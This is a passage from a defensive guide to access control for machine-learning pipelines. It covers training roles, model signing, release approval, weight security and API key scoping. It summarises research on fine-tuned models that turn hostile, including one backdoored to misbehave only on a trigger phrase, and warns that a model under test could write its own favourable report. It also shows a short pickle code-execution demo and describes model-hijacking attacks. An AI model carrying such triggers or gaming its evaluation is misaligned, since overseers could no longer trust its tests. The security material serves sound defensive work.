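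A user could therefore reach all of that data with only the permission to create custom jobs. The user's own permissions P were limited, but the job came with a role R that covered most of the project.

Unit 42 also deployed a harmful model in a test project and found that its code ran under an account with read-only access. That was enough to copy the project's other deployed models and their adapters, the small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning produces. Google fixed both problems after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 advised letting very few people deploy models in a project that holds sensitive or production models.

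Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes another case of broad default permissions, from 2026. The researchers built an agent with Google's development kit, deployed it on Vertex AI, and obtained the credentials of the service agent behind it. With these they could read everything in the customer project's storage areas and access some of Google's private software repositories, though Google confirmed that other controls prevented anyone from altering the production software there.

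In response, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and how. It also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own service account. The development kit's deployment process has since changed, but customers who follow this advice are still responsible for choosing an account with narrow permissions.

The advice to bring one's own account is sound, but it again matters who may choose that account. Google's counterpart to `iam:PassRole` is the `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` permission. If the support assistant ran on Vertex AI, the engineer should have that permission only for the training account.

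### What the job may read and where it may write

Once a job has a fixed role, the company can limit the role's storage permissions to what the job needs. AWS publishes two versions of a policy for training roles. The first uses a wildcard (an asterisk) instead of naming specific storage areas, while the second specifies the input file, the output location and the container repository.

The second version is much better, but it still lets a training job read and write both its input and its output, so the job can overwrite its own training data. In the support assistant, an intruder in the training job could alter the prepared data, and later jobs would train on the altered data. Splitting the statement in two, with read permission for the prepared data and write permission for the output, prevents this.

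The example's candidate-models store needs a similar division, because it holds both the downloaded open-weight model and the new candidates. If the training role can write to the whole store, a compromised job can replace the model that every later job starts from. Keeping the original in a folder that the training role can read but not write to prevents this.

The training role needs no access to the raw data. The dataset worker exists partly to remove customers' names, which would be pointless if a training job could read the originals. For data in tables, the AWS white paper describes a finer control that lets an administrator hide sensitive columns from some roles while others query the same table.

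The company should also specify where output files are stored, because relying on a default location can send them to an outsider. In 2026, Unit 42 described a flaw in the programming tools for Vertex AI. If a user uploaded a model without naming a storage area, the tools generated a name from the project's identifier and region. An attacker who knew the identifier could create a storage area with that name first in their own project. The tools did not check who owned the storage area, so they sent the victim's model to the attacker. The attacker then had a short time to replace it with a harmful one before the victim deployed it.

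A role that could write only to named storage areas belonging to the company would have blocked the upload. AmazonSageMakerJobFullAccess meets the ownership part of that requirement because it covers only storage in the same account. For ordinary storage, AmazonSageMakerFullAccess instead checks for "sagemaker" or "aws-glue" in the name, which a storage area in a stranger's account can also contain. The newer AmazonSageMakerJobFullAccess does allow access to more storage within the company, but a company that writes its own policy can copy just the same-account condition.

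### Internet access

An intruder who controls a training job and can read valuable data still needs a way to get the data out. SageMaker's training programs can reach the internet by default, according to Cloudaware's *SageMaker models should have network isolation enabled*, a copy of one of AWS's security checks. Whoever starts the job can turn on network isolation, which blocks all network calls to and from the program, including calls to other AWS services, and withholds AWS credentials from it.

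The job can still train a model because SageMaker, running outside the isolated program, fetches the data beforehand and saves the model afterwards. According to AWS's *enableNetworkIsolation*, machines that share a training job can still communicate with each other.

Isolation limits what the engineer can do under the over-broad policy above, but it can't replace a narrow `iam:PassRole` permission. Without credentials or a network, her code can't fetch the database password or query the customer database, whichever role she passes. But she still chooses the job's input and output, and SageMaker uses the role to fetch the input and save the output. By passing the data-preparation role, she could copy raw conversations into the prepared-data store and read them from there in a second job.

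Isolation is an option in the request, so whoever starts a job can leave it off. AWS's *Governance and control* describes policies that remove this choice by denying requests. One denies training jobs, processing jobs and three other kinds of request unless they specify a private network, and a similar condition requires isolation. In AWS, an explicit denial overrides any permission the person has.

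If a job runs in a private network, its role needs nine more permissions to create, delete and inspect network connections. For processing jobs, AWS warns customers not to restrict these permissions to particular resources, because the request to create the job would then fail.

### Notebooks

A notebook is a document in which a person writes code a few lines at a time and sees each result immediately. Data scientists use notebooks to look through data and try out ideas before writing a training program. Nobody can list in advance what a notebook will do, so matching its permissions to its needs is harder than for a nightly job.

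On a SageMaker notebook instance, a machine that runs notebooks, everyone who logs in has administrator rights by default. AWS's *Control root access to a SageMaker notebook instance* explains that data scientists need to test different software packages and many can't install them without these rights. A company can turn the rights off. In SageMaker Studio, AWS's newer workspace, each notebook runs in a container that by default has no administrator rights over the machine beneath it.

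These rights apply to one machine, whereas the notebook's execution role determines what its user can reach elsewhere. In the setup AWS's white paper describes, a data scientist's own role mainly needs permission to open Studio, and the execution role provides the rest. A review of the data scientist's own permissions will therefore show little of what they can do. The white paper adds that many customers start with one execution role for notebooks, training jobs and hosted models because it is easy, and often split it later.

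It is worth giving notebooks and training jobs separate roles early. A notebook that starts training jobs needs `iam:PassRole`, and if it shares a role with those jobs, it can pass them all of that role's permissions. With a separate training role, the notebook can have read access to only a small sample of the data, plus permission to pass the training role to SageMaker. However, a notebook user who chooses the training code can still reach everything the training role can access.

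Start-up scripts also let other people use the same role. An administrator can attach a script that runs whenever a notebook instance starts, for example to install a security scanner. The script runs with administrator rights, even if the company has turned these off for users, and with the full permissions of the notebook's execution role. AWS warns that anyone who can edit these scripts and manage notebook instances can run code under that role. The access graph therefore needs an edge from the script's editors to every role it runs under.

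Internet access is also on by default for notebook instances outside a private network, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI controls*. Turning it off would normally stop people from downloading software packages. An older AWS post describes how the software company Intuit solved this by supplying packages from a private collection inside its own network. Data scientists there can install any package in the collection, but presumably have to wait for someone to add new ones.

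Google's recommended groups divide access to notebooks more finely than access to the rest of Vertex AI. Administrators control the templates for notebook machines. Users can create machines only from these templates and can manage only their own machines.

### Fine-tuning as control over behaviour

The permissions described so far control what a job can read, write or contact. But a training job also changes how the model behaves, so an engineer with exactly the right storage permissions can still produce a harmful model, deliberately or by accident.

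In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time when asked a selected set of open questions unrelated to code. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class.

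They also trained a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. A test without that phrase would have found little wrong with it.

Well-meaning teams can also weaken a model's safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, on ten harmful examples removed much of its safety training. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content also weakened it, though less. The models they tested are old, but the support assistant's company, which fine-tunes an open-weight model on customer conversations, should not assume that the developer's safety training survives.

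Someone who can write training data has much of the same power as someone who can start the training job. A file format that can't run code doesn't stop a malicious example, because the example is just text. An intruder in the dataset worker could train the assistant to give customers a fraudulent refund address even after the company had closed every content path. The reach figure of 8 pairs for the fully separated system doesn't count this influence.

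The company should therefore treat a change to the prepared data for a customer-facing model as a change to the model. It could have someone review a fixed version of the dataset and let the production training job read only that version. Tests after fine-tuning need to cover safety as well as the accuracy of answers about orders and returns.

### Room for experiments

Researchers object that limits like these slow their work. An engineer may want to combine two datasets, install a package released yesterday and start ten jobs that afternoon. If each step needs a new permission, she may wait days to run an experiment that takes an hour. AWS partly allows for this by recommending that customers start with ready-made policies and then move towards least privilege, but a company that never makes that move keeps the broad access indefinitely.

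The usual way to give researchers more freedom is to provide an environment that holds no production data or models. Unit 42 recommends separating development and test environments from production, because this makes an attacker less likely to reach insecure models before anyone has fully vetted them. On AWS, the natural boundary is a separate account, because a person can pass a role only to a service in the same account. An engineer who may pass any role in the experimental account still can't pass the production inference role, so a sample policy that is accidentally too broad does less harm.

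Experiments often need realistic data. Invented conversations may lack the misspellings, anger and half-finished sentences of real customers, and a model that does well on them may fail in use. Copies of real conversations with the names removed are more realistic, but people mention their street, employer or illness in the middle of a complaint, and an automatic filter will miss some of these details. A company that allows such copies should accept that its experimental account holds some personal data and restrict access to it accordingly.

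Results also have to leave the experimental account. If the engineer copies a finished model into production, she opens a path for content to move from the company's least controlled environment to its most sensitive one. The company can instead move only her training code, have a colleague review it, and train the model again in production under the narrow training role. This requires a second training run, which is affordable for a small support model but much less so for a large one.

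## Controlling who may release a model and who may read its weights

After the production training job saves a new version of the support model, customers don't get it until the inference service loads it. The right to make the service load a new version is separate from the right to copy the model's weights. Ready-made cloud roles often grant both, although few people or programs need both. The person who approves a release never has to open the weights file, and the program that tests a model has to read the weights but shouldn't decide which version customers get.

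The two rights also protect against different harms. A bad release reaches every customer within minutes, but the company can undo it by restoring the previous version. The company can't recall a stolen copy of the weights, though a thief would gain little from most of them because the support assistant starts from a public model. However, language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so a copy of the fine-tuned version might reveal parts of customers' conversations.

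### From candidate to customers

A release that no single identity can complete alone might go through these steps:

1. The training job saves the new version in the candidate-models store and can write nowhere else.
2. The release pipeline computes a cryptographic hash of each file in the candidate. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes.
3. A testing program loads the candidate and checks its file format, its accuracy and its safety.
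4. Someone other than the engineer who trained the model looks at the results, and at the record of which code and which dataset the job used. If satisfied, this person approves that exact set of hashes.
5. A signing program computes the hashes again, compares them with the approved ones, signs the list and copies the files to the approved-models store.
6. The signing program updates the release record, a small file that names the current version. The inference service reads the record, verifies the signature and refuses to load anything that fails.

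The model files are hashed before the tests so that the approver can sign off on the exact files that were tested. If the approver signed off on "candidate 14" by name, an intruder in the training job could replace the files after the tests, and the pipeline would sign an untested model.

Testing and signing run under separate roles here, whereas the pipeline described so far did both. A malicious model that runs code during the tests can read the candidates, but it can't reach the signing key. The signing program holds the key, but it never loads a model and treats each file as a string of bytes. Code running inside the testing program could still write its own favourable test report. To prevent this, the company can run the model on one machine and have a program on another send the questions and score the answers.

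These steps help little if someone can bypass them. On SageMaker, anyone with permission to update an endpoint can point it at a different model without touching the approved store, and AWS's AmazonSageMakerFullAccess policy includes that permission. Anyone who can edit the inference service's code can delete the signature check. The company therefore has to find every way to change the model in use and require the same approval for each.

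Emergencies need an exception. If the new model starts insulting customers at three in the morning, the engineer on call should be able to restore an earlier approved version, but not release a new one, without waking a colleague. The company should remove versions with known faults from the list she can choose from, because their signatures remain valid even after the faults are found.

### Files that run code when a program loads them

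The format check in the third step matters because many models still come as pickle files. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and one of those instructions can be a call to a Python function, with arguments that the file supplies. This short program shows the effect:

```python
import pickle

class Example:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("This ran during loading",))

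data = pickle.dumps(Example())
pickle.loads(data)
```

The last line only loads the object, yet the message appears. An attacker would replace `print` with a function that runs operating-system commands, which would run with all the permissions of the program that loaded the file.

Safetensors, a format designed for model weights, has no such instructions. The file starts with a header listing the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies them into memory and has nothing to execute. The security site Hive Security recommends safetensors as the best option and suggests being more suspicious of models in any other format. Its second choice is to load pickle files with PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, which restricts what the file's instructions can do. As *PickleBall* found, restricted loading makes some models unusable.

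Converting a pickle file to safetensors protects programs that later load the weights from malicious code in the pickle, but the conversion itself has to load the pickle file once. The company should run the conversion on a temporary machine with no credentials and no network access, and keep only the converted weights.

Safetensors covers only the weights. A model's folder may also contain Python code or a configuration file that makes the loader import code, which is how the flaw in the Transformers library worked. To close the content path from the candidate store to the inference service, the company has to configure the service to reject pickle files and custom code, and keep its loading library up to date.

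### What a signature proves

A model usually consists of several files, so signing only the weights would leave the others open to tampering. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, publishes a format for signing all of a model's files as a unit, OpenSSF Model Signing. According to OpenSSF, the signer lists every file with its hash and signs the list. The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. NVIDIA says it signs each version of its models this way.

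A company can sign a model with a key it keeps itself or, through the open-source project Sigstore, with an identity such as an email address. Anyone verifying an identity-based signature has to specify whose identity they expect. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes both the claimed identity and the service that confirms it. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to check for a specific IBM address. Without that check, a valid signature means little, because an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own account.

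A signature that passes verification shows that someone who controlled the expected key or identity signed this list of files, and that the files haven't changed since. It doesn't show that the model is safe. A signature would also pass on the model that Betley and colleagues trained to misbehave only after a certain phrase, or on a pickle file containing malicious code that the signer hadn't checked for.

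A signature also doesn't show that the rightful owner of the key used it. An intruder who takes over the signing program can sign anything. Sigstore records signatures in a public log, and PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to watch that log for uses of their identity that they don't recognise. Watching the log reveals misuse only after the signing, perhaps quickly, but the inference service may already have loaded the model.

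One practical reason to sign a model, according to OpenSSF, is that the team that trains it is generally not the team that deploys it. In the support assistant, the signature lets the inference service trust a file without trusting everyone who has had access to the store. An intruder who can write to the approved store but can't use the signing key can delete the current model or put an old one back, but can't get a new one loaded.

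### When a model's name changes hands

The company's signature protects a model only after it is signed, but the open-weight model the company starts from comes from someone outside the company. Many programs fetch such models from Hugging Face by name, in the form Author/ModelName. If the author deletes their account, anyone can register the author name.

In *Model Namespace Reuse*, a Unit 42 study, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) examined the Hugging Face models that Google's Vertex AI offered for direct deployment. Several belonged to accounts that no longer existed, though Google still listed the models as verified. The researchers registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded their own model under the old model's name, with code that opened a connection back to their servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained control of the container it ran in, which had only limited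 access to the rest of Google's cloud.

The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, where the researchers obtained the permissions of the machine that served the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names that anyone could claim.

How likely anyone is to notice depends on what happened to the original. If the author deleted the account, the model disappears and programs that rely on it stop working. If the author transferred the model to a new owner before deleting the account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and the programs keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's model, without an outage that might have alerted users.

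Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have gone and blocks deployment of those models. The researchers say the risk remains for anyone who fetches models by name alone.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend specifying a model's exact revision as well as its name. Hugging Face identifies each revision by a hash, so a model recreated under the old name won't have a matching hash and the download will fail. For production systems, they also recommend scanning the model once, then keeping a copy in the company's own storage. The support assistant already has such a copy in its candidate-models store, in the folder that the training role can't write to. Engineers should still search the code for other references, because Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names in default settings, documentation and example notebooks.

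### Who may do what

Google Cloud tells customers to configure its recommended groups to separate duties, but none of those groups is for approving a release. The closest are the administrator and user groups for Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), and both have broader rights than a release needs. The table starts from those groups and adds what the support assistant needs.

| Who | Nearest Google group | Power over the model in use | Access to weights |
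|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Agent Platform users, with fewer rights | Submits candidates | Candidates, through the code her jobs run |
| Approver | None | Approves or refuses candidates trained by others | None |
| Testing program | None (service account) | Writes a test report | Reads the candidates |
| Signing program | None (service account) | Signs approved candidates and updates the release record | Reads candidates, writes approved models |
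| Inference service | None (service account) | None | Reads approved models |
| Engineer on call | Agent Platform users, with fewer rights | Returns to an earlier approved version | None |
| Platform administrator | Agent Platform administrators | Changes permissions if a second administrator agrees | None in normal work |
| Auditor | Audit viewers | None | None |

Members of Google's secrets group administer every secret in the project, so any of them could use the signing key if the company stores it among those secrets. It is safer to keep the key in a service that signs on request and never reveals it. Google's audit group has a general viewing role as well as the right to read logs, but an auditor who only examines releases does not need the viewing role.

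The company should create the service accounts in the table specifically for their tasks. Google Cloud's *Secure enterprise foundation controls for generative AI use cases* warns that some systems give automatically created accounts overly broad roles, and lists turning off these role grants as a required control.

### How much a second person helps

Suppose that an intruder has a 2% chance of taking over the engineer's account in a given year, and the same chance of taking over the approver's. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is

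0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

or 0.04%, which is once in 2,500 years. Requiring a second approval seems to have made the company fifty times safer.

Now suppose that one administrator can reset the password of either account, and that the administrator's own account also has a 2% chance of falling. An intruder who gets it can sign in as the engineer, submit a model, sign in as the approver and approve it. The chance that the intruder controls both approvals becomes

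0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.0204

or 2.04%. That is slightly worse than having no second approver and no such administrator. If resetting either account takes two administrators, whose accounts are again independent, the figure drops to about 0.08%.

The accounts can also be linked if the engineer and the approver get the same phishing emails, share a password manager, or use laptops that the same software can update. The chance of losing both accounts is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the second factor is 2% only if the compromises are independent. If shared phishing emails mean that the approver's account is compromised in a quarter of the cases where the engineer's is, the chance of losing both is 2% × 25% = 0.5%.

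A long list of approvers has a similar effect. If any two of ten people can together complete a release, an intruder needs only two of their accounts, and the chance that at least two are compromised in the same year is 1.6%.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing both approvals |
|---|---|
| Two independent accounts | 0.04% |
| Two administrators needed to reset either account | 0.08% |
| Both people exposed to the same phishing | 0.5% |
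| Any two of ten people | 1.6% |
| One administrator can reset both accounts | 2.04% |

The 2% is an invented figure, so only the ratios are informative. They leave out the easiest attack, in which the intruder takes over only the engineer's account, submits a tampered model and hopes that the approver passes it. If the approver misses half of such models, the yearly chance of a bad release is about 1%, even if the accounts are fully independent, and it returns to 2% if the approver approves everything.

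Approvers can check where a model came from, which matters because they can't inspect its billions of weights and their tests can miss a hidden trigger. If the record shows that the training job ran reviewed code on a dataset someone had examined, under the narrow training role, an intruder with the engineer's account has far fewer ways to tamper with the model. The record has to come from the platform's logs, because an intruder could falsify a record the engineer writes.

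### Keeping the list of readers short

Four programs read the support assistant's weights: the training job, the testing program, the signing program and the inference service. Nobody needs to download a model to a laptop. The company can give read permission to the service accounts of those four programs and set an alert for any other attempt to read the weights.

Encrypting the weights provides a second check if different people control the storage and the key. A storage administrator can then copy the files but can't read them. This works only if few roles can decrypt the weights, so encryption doesn't protect them from a job that has the broad AmazonSageMakerJobFullAccess policy. Backups and local caches need the same restrictions as the original files.

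Read access to the weights is harder to limit at a laboratory whose model was very expensive to train. Researchers want to study the weights directly, engineers want to make the model run faster, and it may run in many data centres at once.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the best-known attempt to set out what protecting such a model would take. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed more than thirty people for it, including security staff at AI companies and specialists from government. The report concentrates on weights because they contain the result of all the spending on data, research and computing. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had reportedly cost $78 million to train. Someone who stole its weights could have run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), with no restrictions or monitoring.

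The report defines five levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop. Each includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, access logs, a second proof of identity at sign-in |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy |
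| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network cut off from the outside, except in production |

RAND includes least privilege in its lowest security level, SL1, as something any organisation should already have. Protection against insiders begins only at SL3, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. An intruder who has taken over an employee's account looks much like an insider, so the same measures help against both.

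The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but agreed less at each higher level. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND concluded in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach SL5.

They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible. If each account has a 2% chance of being taken over in a year, as in the release example, the chance that an intruder takes over at least one is 33% with 20 authorised people and 98% with 200. Even 20 people is too many if any one account is enough to copy the weights.

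Most people who work with a model need to run it, adjust it or measure something about it, and RAND proposes that a program do this for them without giving them the weights file. If 200 people can use that program but only five can read the file directly, the chance that an intruder compromises at least one of those five accounts is about 10%. Requiring two people to approve each direct access lowers the risk further. Some research requires direct access to the weights, and in those cases the company has to choose between security and speed.

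RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the techniques behind a model and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Storage permissions protect these techniques less well than they protect weights, because an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, also from 2026, is a first attempt to turn the framework's highest security level into requirements for data centres.

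### Limiting how fast data can leave

RAND's experts also had a heated debate about limits on outgoing data. The idea is simple. Copying a file of size S through a connection that carries r bytes per second takes

T = S / r

so a low enough limit makes theft too slow to go unnoticed. RAND assumed that leading models take up terabytes. The table compares a model of one terabyte with a small one of 16 gigabytes, which is about right for 8 billion weights at two bytes each.

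| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 16 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 27 minutes |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 44 hours |

With the lower limit, the security team has months to discover the theft of a large model. For a small model like the support assistant's, it has less than two days, which may fall on a weekend when nobody is watching.

Limits on outbound data are hard to apply to the inference service because it has to send answers. A popular chatbot that sends 1,000 answers a second, at two kilobytes each, needs two megabytes per second for its ordinary work. An intruder who could use all of that capacity to send weights would have a terabyte in about six days. This may be why some experts considered such limits extremely useful and others useless. A limit works well on routes that carry little legitimate traffic, such as the one from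 the weight store to the internet, which can be closed almost completely. On the route that carries customers' answers, a limit delays the theft by days at most, so the company also needs to check that outgoing data looks like answers.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also includes rules on protecting weights. The code is voluntary, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its rules on weights apply only to providers of the most advanced models, a group that does not include the support assistant's company. The people who led the drafting assumed that there would be about 5 to 15 such providers.

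The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, publishes the English text as *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter requires signatories to define a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. An appendix lists measures, but signatories can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can introduce the measures in stages as their models become more capable.

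For weights that the provider has not released, the appendix asks for:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- encryption in storage and in transit, with decryption only into temporary memory
- explicit authorisation of each person and program with access, reviewed at least every six months
- security reviews of any software that can reach the weights, and hardening such as limits on its output
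- a limit on how many people have access without such hardened software
- background checks on staff who have, or might reasonably get, access to the weights

The code clearly draws on RAND's report, which it mentions as guidance that providers can measure themselves against. But the code gives no number for how many people may have access, and its appendix does not list two-person approval, which RAND expects from SL3 upwards. A laboratory could follow every listed measure and still let one authorised employee copy the weights alone, unless its own security goal rules that out.

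A model is exempt from the security measures if a more capable one is freely downloadable, because protecting the weaker model has little public benefit. The obligation also ends when a provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

The code treats release as a decision for the company's leadership. A provider may release a model only after finding that its risks are acceptable. The provider's report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, must explain how it reached the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. These rules don't determine which accounts can change the model that customers use, so an engineer with too many permissions could deploy a different version from the one the leadership approved.

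The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these providers on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can now demand information, test a model, require a provider to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission says it prefers to begin with technical discussions and will use these powers where those are not enough.

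Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, but the Act still applies to it, so it must show that it complies in some other way.

### What the laboratories say, and what is known of their practice

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said that two people must authorise access to weights and that it limits the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold them. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI described requiring several people to approve access to storage with sensitive weights, and a research network that sends data only to destinations on a list. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* instead uses RAND's scale to recommend higher security levels for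 more capable models.

All three documents come from the companies themselves, and the first two are older than the models these companies now sell. A statement that two people must authorise access doesn't specify how many people are eligible to authorise it, or whether a single administrator can change the rule. The arithmetic above suggests that those details matter more than the rule itself.

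There is little outside evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) noted that Anthropic had deployed its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model under the Level 3 protections, which shows the standard the company applied but not how well it worked. The speaker in *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops and expected this to become rarer. Keeping weights on laptops would fall short of SL2, which allows them only on servers.

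RAND counted one, or perhaps two, permanent leaks of a leading model's weights by 2024. In the clearer case, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in early 2023, and within about a week anyone could download a copy online.

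## Controlling who may call a model

Most programs that use a model only send requests and receive answers, so they need permission to call it but no access to its weights or role in its release. In the support assistant, only the company's web server should be able to call the inference service. Customers type their questions into a web page and the server passes them on, so customers' browsers never hold a credential for the model.

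Many companies also call models that somebody else runs. Suppose the support assistant sends long complaints to a larger commercial model, which summarises them for the support staff. The company pays the provider for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads or writes. A thief who copies the company's credential for this model can use the model without breaking into anything else, and the provider will bill the company for the thief's requests.

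### What the right to call includes

A company can limit the right to call a model in at least five ways, though providers differ in which limits they offer.

| Limit | Setting for the complaint summaries | What a thief can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One named model | Call the most expensive model on offer |
| Network | Only the addresses of the company's servers | Use the credential from anywhere |
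| Rate | 20,000 tokens a minute | Use up the company's quota and lock it out |
| Cost | $200 a day | Run up a bill until somebody notices |
| Features | Text only, with no stored files or conversations | Read what other programs have uploaded |

*Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) recommends a usage cap and a list of permitted network addresses for every key. The list prevents a stolen key from working at any other address, but it doesn't stop an intruder who runs code on the company's web server, because those requests come from a permitted address.

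Features are the easiest of the five to forget. Some providers store files a customer has uploaded, or long prompts the customer expects to reuse, and a credential that can call the model can often read them too. Summarizing the complaints requires neither stored files nor stored prompts.

In Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for calling models from several developers, a policy can deny use of the premium "priority" service tier, according to AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock Agents*. A policy can also include a condition that requires a particular guardrail, a filter that checks prompts and answers, according to AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock*.

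### A policy for one model

This policy, shortened from a sample in AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*, lets its holder call one model:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "bedrock:InvokeModel",
        "bedrock:InvokeModelWithResponseStream"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:*::foundation-model/anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0"
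    }
  ]
}
```

Both actions call the model, and the second returns the answer piece by piece. The last line names one version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its asterisk covers every AWS region, and a company that uses only one region can replace the asterisk with that region's name. If a program calls the model through an inference profile, a setting that can route requests across several regions, the policy must also name the profile.

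A wildcard policy looks simpler:

```json
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "bedrock:*",
      "Resource": "*"
```

It lets the holder call every model. It also lets them turn off prompt logging, delete guardrails and train custom models, which a program that summarises complaints has no reason to do.

One of AWS's sample policies starts with this wildcard and then denies calls to all but a few approved models. The denial blocks calls to other models, but the holder keeps every other Bedrock permission. The policy may suit an administrator whose choice of models the company wants to limit, but it is a poor one for an application.

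These policies matter more now that Bedrock opens its serverless models (those that AWS runs on shared machines) automatically. AWS customers once had to switch on each model before anyone in the account could call it, and AWS tells those who relied on that step to use policies instead. Anthropic's models still require a form, but a large organisation can submit it once for all its accounts. For organisation-wide rules, AWS prefers a list of approved models to a list of banned ones, because somebody would have to update a ban list whenever a new model came out.

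### Settings, logs and new keys

The web server that requests summaries shouldn't be able to raise its own spending cap. If one account can both call a model and raise the cap, an intruder who steals that account can do both. Unit 42's 2026 report on stolen AI access describes attackers who use developers' stolen accounts to create new keys, set up more models, remove billing limits, and disable usage alerts and logging.

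AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* includes a sample role that can call a model for which the company has reserved capacity, but can't manage that capacity or see any information about it.

Prompt logs need separate access controls. The support assistant's prompts include order records, so anyone who reads the prompt log can see part of the customer database without having permission to open the database itself. An engineer investigating slow answers usually needs only the times and sizes of requests. On AWS, the CloudTrail activity log records that a call took place but not its text. The company has to turn on prompt logging separately and choose where to store the prompts, so it can let fewer people read them than can read CloudTrail.

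The right to create keys deserves particular care because a key that an intruder creates through an employee's account still works after the employee's password is changed. AWS has one permission for creating long-term Bedrock keys, `iam:CreateServiceSpecificCredential`, and another for using any Bedrock key, `bedrock:CallWithBearerToken`. Short-term keys are harder to control because users generate them on their own machines. AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys* explains that AWS therefore can't block or log their creation. A company that doesn't want them can only deny their use.

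### Old Google keys that could open Gemini

An API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request, can also gain permissions without anyone editing it. For more than a decade, Google told developers that the API keys for services such as Google Maps were not secrets and instructed them to paste the keys into public web pages. These keys identified a project for billing.

Google later allowed the same kind of key to authenticate requests to Gemini, its family of AI models. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, written by Leon for the security company Truffle Security, describes the consequence. A developer puts a Maps key on a website, and three years later a colleague switches on Gemini in the same project for a prototype. If nobody has restricted the old key, it now works for Gemini too. Anyone who copies it from the page's source can read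 files and cached prompts that the project has stored with Gemini, use up the project's quota and add to its bill. Google sent no warning when a key gained this access.

Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google. One key had been on a Google product's public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The researchers were able to use it to retrieve a list of Gemini models.

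Leon reported the flaw on November 21, 2025. Google first said the behaviour was intended, then reclassified it as a bug on December 2 after seeing the examples from its own sites. It began blocking the exposed keys from accessing Gemini and promised to fix the cause.

Google fixed this in stages. On May 7, 2026, it began blocking unrestricted keys that had long been dormant. Gemini stopped accepting any unrestricted key on June 19 (Google, 2026). Google also planned to reject all keys of the old type by September 2026, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026). The replacement keys, which Google calls auth keys, each belong to a service account and work only with Gemini by default.

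An access graph drawn before the colleague's prototype would have shown the Maps key as harmless. Switching on a new service can change what a component can reach as much as a new permission does, so it is a good reason to recalculate it.

### Stolen access for resale

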